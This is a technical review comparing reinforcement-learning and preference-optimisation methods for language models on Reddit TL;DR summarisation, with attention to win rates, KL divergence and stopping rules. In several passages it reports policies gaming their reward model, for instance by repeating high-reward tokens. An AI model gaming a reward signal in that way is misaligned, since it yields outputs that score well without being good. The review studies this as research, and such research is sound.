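*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a decline, measured against a fixed opponent. The Beam team trained a language model with GRPO and tracked its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, on a scale fixed by one anchor model. Under the first training recipe, the rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Under the second, it levelled off early, and under the final recipe it rose throughout training.

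The missing comparison on TL;DR would also have tested how far to trust Skywork's scores. The axis for the 1.7B validation reward runs from 8 to 16, so the policies probably gained several points during training. If Skywork's scores followed the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of 5 points would mean people preferred the trained policy's summary to the starting model's more than 99% of the time. A few hundred GPT-5 comparisons would have shown whether the real figure was close to that.

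The published win rates allow a rough check on the second half of each run. Among the 8B policies, GOPO at step 100 had a win rate of 0.58 against GRPO at step 100 but only 0.52 against GRPO at step 200, so GRPO apparently improved in between. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the final GRPO policy would beat its halfway checkpoint about 56% of the time. The same method gives an estimate for GOPO, because its halfway and final checkpoints were both compared with the final GRPO policy.

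| Policy | Final GRPO against halfway GRPO | Final GOPO against halfway GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 56% | 52% |
| 4B | 52% | 54% |
| 1.7B | 52% | 56% |

None of the six estimates is below 50%, so GPT-5's judgements show no sign of either policy getting worse late in training. This evidence is weak because each estimate combines two noisy win rates, and would have a margin of error of about 6 points even with 500 posts in each comparison. The estimates also don't cover the first half of training or reflect faults that both GPT-5 and Skywork miss.

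### The printed summaries

The paper prints six summaries of one post, one from each of the two 8B policies at steps 75, 150 and 200. The poster had cut calories for two weeks and suffered tiredness and terrible headaches, which stopped when they returned to their old habits. They ruled out caffeine withdrawal because they had not given up coffee.

All three GRPO summaries wrongly state that the poster avoids caffeine, while the GOPO summaries correctly state that the poster has ruled it out as a cause. Choi and colleagues take such examples as a sign that GOPO produces fewer unsupported details. But GOPO's summary at step 75 ends with a lesson about "balanced, sustainable approaches" that does not appear in the printed part of the post, and all three GOPO summaries omit the two-week duration, which the two later GRPO summaries keep. One post is not enough evidence to determine which algorithm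 is more faithful.

The summaries' length is more informative, because all six are far longer than a normal TL;DR. Each is labelled "(99 words)", although a simple count gives between 80 and 100. Even the shortest is well above Stiennon and colleagues' 48-token limit for human summaries. The policies seem to have learnt to write a paragraph covering most of the post, where a Reddit user would write a sentence or two. A future comparison with human-written summaries would have to allow for the judge's possible bias towards length.

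The paper doesn't explain the inaccurate word counts. If the policies wrote them, the cause may be the prompt, the starting model or the reward, and it would be worth checking whether Skywork scores summaries higher when they end with a word count. The paper also doesn't report the average summary length for either algorithm, so a difference in length could explain some of GOPO's wins.

### Chat and instruction following

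Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison on UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, and found a smaller advantage for GOPO. At a decoding temperature of 0.5, its win rate averaged 0.51 for the 1.7B policy and 0.53 for the 4B and 8B policies, and GRPO won at 5 of the 28 checkpoints. GOPO matched GRPO's final validation reward at step 175 of 250 for the 4B policy and step 125 of 200 for the 8B policy, so it was about 1.4 and 1.6 times as fast. The claim that GOPO is twice as fast therefore fits the TL;DR results better than the chat results.

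The other test, IFEval, measures instruction following without a learned judge. Its prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or staying within a length limit. The team trained the 1.7B policy on Tulu-3, an instruction dataset, again using Skywork as the reward model. They compared the best checkpoint from each algorithm at three decoding temperatures.

The scores for these best checkpoints all lie between 0.779 and 0.785, a difference of about three of the 571 test prompts. The standard error of a single score is about ten prompts. GOPO's reward was higher throughout this experiment too, and it matched GRPO's final validation reward at step 300 of 500. The extra reward brought almost no improvement on the only measure in the paper that doesn't involve a learned model.

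Both algorithms had their best IFEval scores around steps 250 to 325, with 35% to 50% of the training budget left. GOPO's validation reward was higher at step 500 than at step 300, so it kept rising after the benchmark score had stopped improving. This matches the definition of over-optimisation, but the score differences are so small that the apparent peak may be chance. IFEval also covers only the part of answer quality that a program can check, so the policies may have improved in ways it misses.

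### Independent evidence on ranking rewards

In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GOPO and GRPO as baselines for their own method. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 2,560 general queries for 480 steps, with eight answers per query. A larger Qwen model scored each answer separately against three to five criteria written for that query.

| Benchmark | GOPO | GRPO | Pairwise Rank |
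|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 62.57 | 63.85 | 83.08 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 31.53 | 33.08 | 40.93 |
| WildBench | 59.50 | 60.16 | 60.36 |
| WritingBench | 60.53 | 61.98 | 61.58 |
| Average | 53.53 | 54.77 | 61.49 |

GOPO scored 0.7 to 1.6 points lower than GRPO on all four benchmarks. Any one of these gaps could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the advantage that Choi and colleagues found.

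The set-up may have disadvantaged GOPO. Scores built from a few criteria tie more often than a reward model's, and GOPO's formula doesn't cover ties. Each step also used only 16 queries (three passes over 2,560 queries in 480 steps), compared with 128 in the TL;DR experiment, so mistakes in ordering near-equal answers had less chance to average out. This experiment gives reason to doubt that GOPO's TL;DR results carry over to other kinds of reward, but it doesn't refute them.

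Pairwise Rank bases its reward on direct comparisons between answers instead of a separate score for each one. It beat GOPO by 8 points on average, which suggests that how the order is obtained may matter more than the choice between ranks and z-scores.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) offers an explanation. In its experiment, two LLM judges assessed simulated landings, and both were more accurate when they compared landings than when they scored each one alone. The stronger judge ranked landings better than the weaker one but scored them worse, because it gave so many landings either 0 or 9 that half of the pairs tied.

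The case for GOPO also rests on comparisons, but during policy training Skywork scores each summary alone and GOPO sorts the scores. Those scores probably tie much less often than an LLM judge's, so ranking loses less information than it did for the landings. But evidence that models are good at direct comparison doesn't show that an order derived from separate scores is equally reliable.

Pairwise Rank may also have outperformed GOPO because its policy learnt what the judge prefers in side-by-side comparisons. Shen and colleagues used the same Qwen model to supply the training reward and to judge the benchmarks. About 94% of Pairwise Rank's total gain over GOPO came from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, which compare an answer with another model's answer. It gained only about 1 point each on WildBench and WritingBench. The improvement might have been much smaller with a different judge.

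Choi and colleagues say GOPO amplifies small score differences on purpose. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also magnifies them. In *GARDO* (2025), removing this division when training image generators reduced reward hacking and improved scores on measures not used in training. Those scores were still below the starting model's, even though the training reward was high. It would be useful to compare GOPO's summaries with its starting model's on such measures too.

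## How other optimisers compare on TL;DR

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO only with GRPO. Other teams have tested more than a dozen algorithms on the same Reddit posts, including several that learn from preference pairs without sampling summaries. Each team chose its own starting model, reward model and judge.

### DPO and the early comparisons with PPO

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) begins from the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

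r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the rescaling constant for the post. Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible summary. But it is the same for two summaries of one post, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

loss = −log σ(m), with m = β log-ratio(chosen) − β log-ratio(rejected).

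The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a summary and the starting model's. DPO therefore fits the policy to the labelled pairs much as one would fit a reward model, without a critic or any sampling during training.

In the 2023 paper by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Both policies were built from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. A weak PPO run would have made this result easier to get, and PPO has many settings that can be chosen badly. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues later documented these settings in their open reproduction. Their PPO policies with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released.

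Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO's critic is unnecessary for this kind of training. They reported better TL;DR summaries from RLOO than from PPO, DPO or RAFT, a simpler method that fine-tunes the policy on the best-scoring summary in each group. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes the argument as being that group methods help mainly by avoiding the bias of a critic's forecasts.

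PPO's λ setting controls how much it relies on those forecasts. At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel out, and each token's advantage is the final reward minus the forecast made just before that token. The three-token summary from the earlier example would have advantages of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 0.58, 0.09 and 0.30. Ahmadian and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best. Brown and colleagues found that about 0.95 worked best for their own critic-based method, although it sometimes learnt faster early in training with higher values. These results need not conflict, since the algorithms differ.

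Zhang, Hong and colleagues point out that many of these methods share one form. Each moves the policy along ∇ log π(y | x) for every summary, multiplied by a weight:

| Method | Weight on each summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 for every human-written summary |
| RAFT | 1 for the best-scoring summary in the group, 0 for the rest |
| GRPO | The reward's z-score within the group |
| DPO | σ(−m) for the chosen summary, −σ(−m) for the rejected one |
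| GVPO | (Reward − group mean) − β × (log-ratio − group mean) |

Supervised fine-tuning and RAFT only raise the probability of the summaries they train on. The other three methods also lower the probability of some summaries, so they can learn from bad ones but can also move the policy away from acceptable text.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise too, although it produces no reward curve that could mislead anyone. Its loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, if training makes the chosen summary e¹⁰ times more probable and the rejected one e¹⁰ times less probable, the gap is 20 nats, m is 2.0, and the loss is 0.13. The gap and the loss are the same if training makes the chosen summary e⁵ times less probable and the rejected one e²⁵ times less probable. In this second case, the policy has become less likely to write the summary that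 the labeller chose, and the lost probability has gone to other summaries, perhaps to kinds that no labeller compared.

For a pair with a single label, the loss also keeps falling as the gap widens. At m = 2.0 the weight σ(−m) is still 0.12, so training continues to widen the gap, even for pairs where a second labeller would have chosen the other summary. A smaller β makes this worse, because at β = 0.05 the gap must reach 40 nats before m = 2.0.

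Zhang, Hong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that DPO's loss can have more than one minimum, and that its correlation with the true objective can weaken during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that on TL;DR, win rates for DPO and two related methods rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model, much as they do for reinforcement learning with a reward model. The early peaks that Nguyen and colleagues found, after 30–40% of the data, fit this pattern.

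Nguyen and colleagues' remedy uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. They multiply each pair's loss by the ratio of the policy's probability of writing that pair to the starting model's. In the first case above, the ratio is e¹⁰ × e⁻¹⁰ = 1, and the pair keeps its full weight. In the second, it is e⁻⁵ × e⁻²⁵ = e⁻³⁰, and the pair almost drops out of training. The policy therefore stops adjusting to pairs that it would no longer write. They also cap the ratio, because a few very large values could otherwise dominate a batch. The cap makes training steadier but adds some bias.

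This remedy stops old pairs from pushing the policy further, but it can't supply information about the new summaries the policy has started to write.

### GVPO: fitting the policy to the size of the rewards

Group Variance Policy Optimization (GVPO) also relies on the cancellation of Z(x), but for whole groups. Its weights add up to zero within each group, so any constant shared by the group drops out. Minimising its loss makes β times the log-ratio of each summary, measured from the group average, match the reward measured from the group average:

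loss = ½ × sum over the group of [β(log-ratio − mean log-ratio) − (reward − mean reward)]².

With only two summaries per post, this loss has the same form as the loss in REBEL, a 2024 algorithm that fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards.

In the earlier group with rewards of 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −1.0, GVPO's weights equal Dr. GRPO's advantages at the first update because all the log-ratios are zero. The top summary's weight starts at 2.6 and shrinks as the summary becomes more probable. With β = 1, the weight reaches zero once the summary's log-ratio is 2.6 nats above the group average, and is negative beyond that. GRPO's advantage for the same summary would stay at 1.71 however far the policy had moved, and only clipping and the separate KL penalty would restrain the policy.

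Zhang, Hong and colleagues prove that GVPO's loss has a single best policy, the one that maximises reward under the KL penalty. This remains true when the summaries come from an older policy or another source, provided that source could have written anything the reference policy could. GVPO therefore doesn't need the probability ratios, which can become very large, that PPO and GRPO use to correct for outdated samples.

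Reaching the exact optimum gives no protection if the reward is wrong. In Gans's three-output example, the optimal policy's acceptability rises and then collapses as the penalty weakens. Another GVPO theorem shows how the penalty can weaken unnoticed. The algorithm as printed uses the previous policy as its reference at each step, instead of the original starting model. If the policy fully solves each step, n steps with penalty weight β give the same result as one step with weight β/n.

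In the example from Gans with β = 1, this means acceptability would peak after about 29 steps, where β/n is 0.035, and fall below the untrained model's after about 120. These numbers don't apply to TL;DR, because real updates solve each step only partly. But two GVPO runs with the same β and different lengths have different penalties relative to the starting model, and a comparison that reports only β would not show this.

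Both human raters and LLM judges preferred GVPO's summaries to DPO's on TL;DR. One possible reason is that GVPO uses the size of each reward gap, while DPO uses only which summary in a pair is better. If so, this would count against the premise behind GOPO, which discards the gaps. But GVPO and DPO also differ in how they use groups and in their stopping behaviour, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using the gaps.

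### KLQ: the same reward, but a higher win rate

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), the algorithm that Brown and colleagues propose, replaces PPO's separate training objectives for the policy and the critic with a single one. It defines the value of writing token a after the partial summary s as

Q(s, a) = τ log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + V(s),

where V is the critic's forecast and τ is the weight on the KL penalty. The formula comes from rearranging the best policy for a single token, just as DPO's comes from rearranging the best policy for a whole summary. KLQ then trains Q to match the returns that the sampled summaries earned, by minimising the squared difference. Since the policy is part of Q, fitting Q also changes the policy.

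In the three-token summary, the critic's forecast V before the first token is 0.4 and the advantage is 0.58, so the target for Q is 0.98. At the start of training the policy equals the starting model, so Q is also 0.4. If V stayed fixed, closing the gap at τ = 0.05 would require the token's log-ratio to rise by 11.6 nats, making the token about 100,000 times more probable. Few tokens start with a probability low enough to rise that much. A change in V affects Q 20 times as much as the same change in the log-ratio, so adjusting V can close much of the gap.

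Brown and colleagues prove that fully solving one KLQ update gives the same policy as a modified version of PPO, in which a penalty for moving away from the previous policy replaces clipping. The penalty's weight is τ(1 − α)/α, where α sets how far the training targets move from the old values towards the new returns. Their experiments use α = 1, which makes this penalty zero. The learning rate and the number of passes over the batch (four) then limit each update.

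The researchers tested KLQ and PPO with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a reward model of the same size. Each run used 75,000 sampled summaries and took 5 hours and 16 minutes on four A100 processors. The two algorithms reached similar final rewards. Their curves of reward against KL divergence, plotted by varying the KL weight, also looked alike, and the researchers attribute the differences mostly to noise. Both algorithms used PPO's default settings, so KLQ might improve with its own tuning.

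GPT-4o mini nevertheless preferred KLQ's summaries at every KL weight tested, particularly the higher ones. If this reflects a real difference in quality, a plot of reward against KL is not enough to compare two algorithms. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ may generalise better because it treats the KL penalty in a more principled way.

The evidence is limited, however. The judge compared summaries of only 32 posts, seeing each pair in both orders, and the plot's error bars are 80% intervals, not the usual 95%. A win rate of 65% on 32 posts has a 95% interval from about 48% to 82%. The result repeats across several KL weights, but every comparison used the same 32 posts, so if those posts happened to suit KLQ, they would favour it at every weight. The paper also reports neither summary lengths nor a comparison with the starting model. Judging 500 posts would cost little compared with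 the training and would show whether the difference exists.

### DRPO: using the labels to correct the preference model

PPO inherits the errors of its reward model. DPO avoids the reward model but relies on an accurate starting model for its log-ratios. Xu and colleagues designed doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) to work as long as at least one of the two models is accurate.

DRPO aims to maximise total preference, the policy's win rate against the reference policy. A direct estimate would sample new summaries from the policy and ask a preference model how often each would beat the summaries in the dataset. DRPO adds a correction based on the human labels. For a labelled pair, let Z be 1 if the labeller chose the first summary and 0 otherwise, let ĝ be the preference model's predicted probability of that choice, and let w₁ and w₂ be the policy's probability for each summary divided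 by the reference policy's. The correction is

½ (w₁ − w₂)(Z − ĝ).

If the preference model is right, Z − ĝ averages zero, and so does the correction. The correction offsets any error in the model, provided the ratios w are right.

For example, suppose a post has two possible summaries, A and B. The reference policy writes them equally often, the policy writes A 80% of the time, and 70% of people prefer A to B. The true total preference is 0.56. If the preference model always predicts 0.5, the direct estimate is 0.50. The ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the correction from a labelled pair containing both summaries averages ½ × (1.6 − 0.4) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.12. Half of all pairs contain both, and the rest contribute nothing on average, so the total correction is 0.06 and the estimate becomes 0.56.

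If the preference model is right but someone wrongly believes the reference policy writes A 80% of the time, both ratios are 1. The correction then vanishes, and the direct estimate is already 0.56. With both mistakes, the estimate stays at 0.50.

Xu and colleagues tested the estimate on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. The table gives the mean squared error for a 7-billion-parameter model:

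| Preference model | Reference policy | 500 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.0022 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Random | Correct | 0.0249 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.0669 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Random | Wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

One correct component clearly helps. But with a random preference model, the error barely falls between 2,000 and 3,000 pairs, though in theory it should shrink towards zero. The remaining error corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13 in a probability. A likely cause is the cap of 100 on the ratios, which leaves some of the bias uncorrected.

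For training on TL;DR, they clipped the ratios far more tightly, to between 0.04 and 2.5. A ratio of 2.5 corresponds to a log-ratio of about 0.9 nats, while the final policies of Stiennon and colleagues were 14 to 18 nats from their starting models. If a DRPO policy moved a similar distance, many ratios would be clipped, and the double robustness guarantee would no longer fully hold. DRPO may still work well in practice, since even a reduced correction uses labels that PPO ignores during policy training.

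Xu and colleagues used the same public 1-billion-parameter starting model and reward model as Brown and colleagues. A GPT-4o-based judge preferred DRPO's summaries to those from both PPO and DPO by what they describe as a substantial margin. They also compared DRPO with seven variants of DPO:

| Opponent | DRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO | 98.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
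| rDPO | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| ORPO | 57.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests 200 posts per comparison. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the result against ORPO is about 51% to 64%, so DRPO's lead could be very small. The 98.5% against IPO probably reflects IPO's training run more than the two algorithms. The team tried three KL weights for PPO but left DPO and most of its variants at a software library's default settings. Defaults that suit one loss can fail badly with another.

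The judge was instructed to favour the summary that removes unnecessary detail, and then the shorter one if it keeps the main idea. The instructions did not mention accuracy. In one printed example, a poster describes how he and his friends spent two weeks looking for a younger pupil just to praise his name, and the pupil took it for a hazing ritual. DRPO's summary says the search lasted four weeks and that the pupil was "devastated", neither of which is in the post. DPO's summary says the search lasted about four years and is barely grammatical. The judge reasonably preferred DRPO's summary, but praised its clarity and concision without mentioning the invented details.

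PPO collapsed in two ways in these experiments. On TL;DR, the critic failed to fit the rewards with low-precision arithmetic, so Xu and colleagues trained PPO in full 32-bit precision and their other models in a 16-bit format. On a separate dialogue task, the policy hacked the reward model by repeating high-reward tokens. This happened when the reward model had overfitted or become too confident, and they report that the KL penalty was ineffective in those cases.

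Confidence has this effect because the best policy depends on reward divided by β, so a reward model that doubles every score gap halves the effective penalty even though β is unchanged. The team chose a reward model trained for one pass over the data, with an accuracy of 72.1%, instead of the versions trained for two or three. Anyone who sees this kind of collapse should therefore check the spread of the reward scores before blaming the optimiser.

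### R2M: updating the reward model during training

All the methods so far take the reward model or the labels as fixed. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, leave the optimiser alone and change the reward model as the policy learns. Their method, R2M, adds the following to an ordinary RLOO or GRPO run:

1. When the policy writes a summary, the code saves its hidden states, the lists of numbers that its last layer computes for each token.
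2. The reward model reads the summary as usual and produces one list of numbers for it. A small added attention layer uses that list to extract relevant information from the policy's hidden states.
3. The scoring layer scores a mixture of the original list and the extracted information. The original has all the weight at first, and its share falls smoothly during training, down to a set minimum.
4. After the policy's update, the code takes the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries in each group as a preference pair. It trains the attention and scoring layers on these pairs and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen.

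The last step is cheap because it needs no human labels, but it can reinforce the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates summaries that end in a plea for help, such a summary may be chosen as the winner of its pair, and the update will strengthen the mistake. Any correction has to come from the policy's hidden states. Huang, Xia and colleagues show that these states carry relevant information, since answers with the same preference label have more similar states than answers with different labels, especially in the deeper layers.

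R2M's training loss adds an entropy term, with a weight of 0.3, to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. This term is meant to stop scores from bunching together late in training, when the policy's answers become alike. R2M converts the scores in a group to z-scores, turns these into probabilities with a softmax, and minimises their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread.

Huang, Xia and colleagues say this second part enlarges reward gaps, but z-scores don't depend on the overall size of the gaps. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 1.01, and so do scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give a lower entropy of 0.79. Minimising the entropy therefore favours one clear winner with the other scores equal, which is nearly the opposite of GOPO's even spacing. Only the Bradley-Terry part directly widens the gap between the top and bottom scores.

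The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on TL;DR using about a million sampled summaries of at most 50 tokens. The starting model's win rate was 42.3%.

| Reward model | With GRPO | With RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, frozen | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| R2M structure, never updated | 51.1% | 50.6% |
| Further trained on preference data before the run | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 67.0% | 66.9% |
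| Full R2M | 81.0% | 81.6% |

R2M adds about 6 points to either optimiser. With RLOO, that gain would exceed sampling error if the team judged more than about 330 posts per policy.

Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states lowered the win rate by about 8 points. The main text describes this variant as better than the ordinary algorithms, which is true in the paper's dialogue tests but not on TL;DR. The drop would be expected if a reward model reinforces its mistakes when it learns from its own outputs. It also makes R2M's gain more surprising, because adding the hidden states would have to turn an 8-point loss into a 6-point gain.

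Further training may have given a weak result simply because it adapted the reward model to the wrong task. The paper describes that baseline as trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and answers, and the team may have used the same data for the TL;DR version.

Two other algorithms, ReMax and REINFORCE++, reached 75.1% and 74.3% with the ordinary reward model. ReMax subtracts the score of the policy's most probable answer, and REINFORCE++ normalises rewards over the whole batch. All four optimisers finished within 1 point of each other, a difference that would take about 14,000 posts per policy to confirm. Changing the reward model moved the result by up to 31 points in this experiment, so a team with limited time would probably gain more from improving the reward model than from changing the optimiser.

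R2M's reward curves can't show whether it prevents over-optimisation. On dialogue tasks, RLOO with R2M gets higher rewards than plain RLOO, but the two were scored by different reward models, one of which changed during training. The R2M policies also moved further from their starting models. Huang, Xia and colleagues conclude that the method allows larger updates without over-optimisation, mainly because the final policies did better on benchmarks. Those results support the claim for the end of training. Scoring the policies throughout the run with a gold reward model or a judge would show whether quality was still rising at that point or had already started to fall.

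A test of the reward model itself gives better evidence. Its accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the 8-billion-parameter dialogue policy's length-adjusted win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% for plain RLOO. So the hidden states seem to supply useful information, at least on dialogue.

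### Why the results do not form a ranking

The table lists one result for each of the main comparisons.

| Source | Comparison | Policy | Reward model used in training | Scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues | DPO against PPO | GPT-J, 6B | None for DPO | Human raters | DPO wins 58% |
| Choi and colleagues | GOPO against GRPO | Qwen3, 8B | Skywork, 8B | GPT-5 | GOPO wins 57% on average |
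| Brown and colleagues | KLQ against PPO | Pythia, 1B | Pythia, 1B | GPT-4o mini, 32 posts | KLQ ahead at every KL weight |
| Xu and colleagues | DRPO against ORPO | Pythia, 1B | Pythia, 1B, for DRPO | GPT-4o-based judge | DRPO wins 57.5% |
| Zhang, Hong and colleagues | GVPO against DPO | 1.5B | Public reward model | Human raters, 100 samples | GVPO wins 66% |
| Huang, Xia and colleagues | RLOO with and without R2M | Pythia, 2.8B | Updated or frozen | Win rate against a common opponent | 81.6% and 75.3% |

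R2M's 81.6% win rate is the highest, but it measures something different from the other results. The opponent was probably the human-written summary. It can't have been the starting model, which scored 42.3% and would have scored about 50% against itself. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if R2M beats a common opponent 81.6% of the time and plain RLOO does so 75.3% of the time, R2M would beat RLOO in about 59% of direct comparisons. That advantage is about the same size as GOPO's over GRPO or DRPO's over ORPO.

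Two rows that both include DPO can't be combined to compare the other methods either. GVPO beat DPO 66% of the time and DPO beat PPO 58% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model would imply that GVPO beats PPO 73% of the time. But the two DPO policies had little in common beyond their loss function. The 2023 policy had 6 billion parameters and learnt from human labels, while the one in the GVPO comparison had 1.5 billion and learnt from a reward model's scores.

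The papers also differed in how carefully they tuned each method. Brown and colleagues ran KLQ with settings that others had tuned for PPO, which probably understates KLQ's performance. Xu and colleagues left most of the methods they compared with DRPO at default settings, which probably overstates DRPO's advantage. DRPO's win rate ranges from 57.5% to 98.5% depending on the opponent, a far wider spread than among the direct comparisons in the table.

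## Deciding how long to train and how far the policy may move

Any of these comparisons might have come out differently after half or twice as much training. Summary quality often rises and then falls as a policy trains against a learned reward, so the result depends on where each run stops relative to its peak. Stopping both runs after the same number of steps doesn't make the comparison fair, because one algorithm can move the policy much further per step than another.

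### What a training step is worth

Choi and colleagues give a formula for the effect of one small update. With learning rate η and gradient g, the KL divergence between the policies before and after the update is roughly

½ η² gᵀFg,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the policy's probabilities react to a change in its parameters. Doubling the learning rate therefore quadruples the KL of a step.

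The total KL also depends on whether successive steps point in the same direction. If 100 steps of 0.0001 nats all do, their lengths add up and the total is 100² × 0.0001 = 1 nat. If they point in random directions, their squared lengths add up instead, and the total is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 nats. Runs without a KL penalty are closer to the first case, since their KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

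| Setting | Effect on the drift per step |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Doubling it quadruples the KL |
| Posts per batch | Fewer posts make the gradient noisier, so more of the movement is random |
| Summaries per post | Changes the noise and, under GOPO, the size of the advantages |
| Advantage scale | Advantages 1.31 times as large give 1.71 times the KL, although Adam cancels much of this |
| Updates per batch | Four passes over one batch may count as one step or as four |

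These settings vary a lot between published runs, and even within one paper. In their experiments with human-feedback-style rewards, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, choosing 5 × 10⁻⁶ for gradient regularisation (the defence described below) and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the methods they compared it with. All else equal, a step at the higher rate produces 2.8 times as much KL as a step at the lower rate, and 25 times as much as a step at the 10⁻⁶ that Choi and colleagues use.

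### KL divergence as a unit

KL divergence from the starting model measures how far the policy has moved, so it reflects the effect of most of these settings. But the logged value is only an estimate. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes the usual shortcut, which saves memory by storing the probability of only the token the policy wrote, rather than of every possible token, and using the log-ratio for that token.

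In the three-summary example from the first section, the true KL is 0.203 nats, but an estimate from a single sample is 0.47, −0.69 or −1.39. These estimates have a standard deviation of 0.55, so an average over 100 samples has a standard error of 0.055, about a quarter of the true value. Training runs average over many more samples, but a small gap between two KL curves can still be noise.

KL values also depend on whether they are summed over a whole answer or averaged per token. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues report the sum, while some training code logs the average. For a 130-token summary, 0.4 nats per token adds up to 52 nats, whereas 0.4 nats in total is a very small change. A policy that learns to write longer summaries will also accumulate more total KL at the same drift per token.

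KL doesn't always rise steadily during training. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL and finds a hook-shaped curve for standard RLHF, as the policy drifts too far and then comes part of the way back as training converges. A rule that stops the run when KL first reaches a target could therefore stop it too early.

Plotting quality against KL for many checkpoints avoids relying on one stopping point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues did this for 22 runs on film reviews, measuring every 100 steps and using KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO. Their task had a known true reward, so they could plot real quality. On TL;DR, Brown and colleagues could plot only the reward model's score. A higher curve on a plot of reward model score doesn't guarantee better summaries, because Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty could raise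 the proxy score at a given KL without improving the gold score.

Brown and colleagues also had to smooth their curves. Some policies that moved further from the starting model scored lower than policies that moved less. They attributed this to noise in training. One run per setting is too few to draw such a curve reliably.

### GOPO's stopping rule

Choi and colleagues use KL to decide how long the larger policies train. For each task, they train the 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 500 steps and record its KL as KL*. A larger policy then trains until the first step k at which

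KL(GOPO policy after k steps ‖ starting model) ≥ KL*.

Choi and colleagues reason that a larger model needs less training because it is already more capable. They describe KL as a budget that different policies can use up fairly.

But the formula uses only GOPO's KL, and GRPO has to stop at the same step. GRPO drifts about half as fast, so it stops well below the KL that GOPO reaches. If it kept drifting at the same rate, it would need roughly 400 steps instead of 200 at 8B, and 500 instead of 250 at 4B, to reach that KL.

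The early stop limited GRPO's improvement if quality was still rising, or prevented further decline if quality had started to fall. Choi and colleagues give no evidence that quality peaks near KL*, since they chose the 500 steps without an independent measure of quality.

### A lead at equal steps can disappear at equal KL

Suppose two algorithms, Fast and Slow, reach the same quality at any given KL. Quality follows the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, d(1 − 0.4 ln d), where d is the square root of the KL. Fast increases d by twice as much as Slow in each step. The checkpoints are invented, and the win rates are calculated by treating quality as a Bradley-Terry score.

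| Step | Slow's KL | Slow's quality | Fast's KL | Fast's quality | Fast's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.45 | 61% |
| 200 | 4 | 1.45 | 16 | 1.78 | 58% |
| 300 | 9 | 1.68 | 36 | 1.70 | 50% |
| 400 | 16 | 1.78 | 64 | 1.35 | 39% |

A team that stopped at step 200 would recommend Fast, and one that stopped at step 400 would recommend Slow. But the two perform equally well at equal KL. Fast at step 100 and Slow at step 200 both have a KL of 4 and a quality of 1.45, so each would win half of the comparisons between them. Fast saves computing time, but Slow might save as much with a higher learning rate.

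Under this formula, Fast loses its lead to Slow when Slow has covered 68% of the distance to the peak and Fast has gone 36% beyond it, whatever coefficients replace the invented ones.

The GOPO paper contains something close to an equal-KL comparison, although Choi and colleagues present it as a test of speed. They compared early GOPO policies with final GRPO policies that had drifted about as far from the starting model.

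| Policy | GOPO's win rate at equal steps, first half | Equal steps, second half | Near-equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 4B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1.7B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

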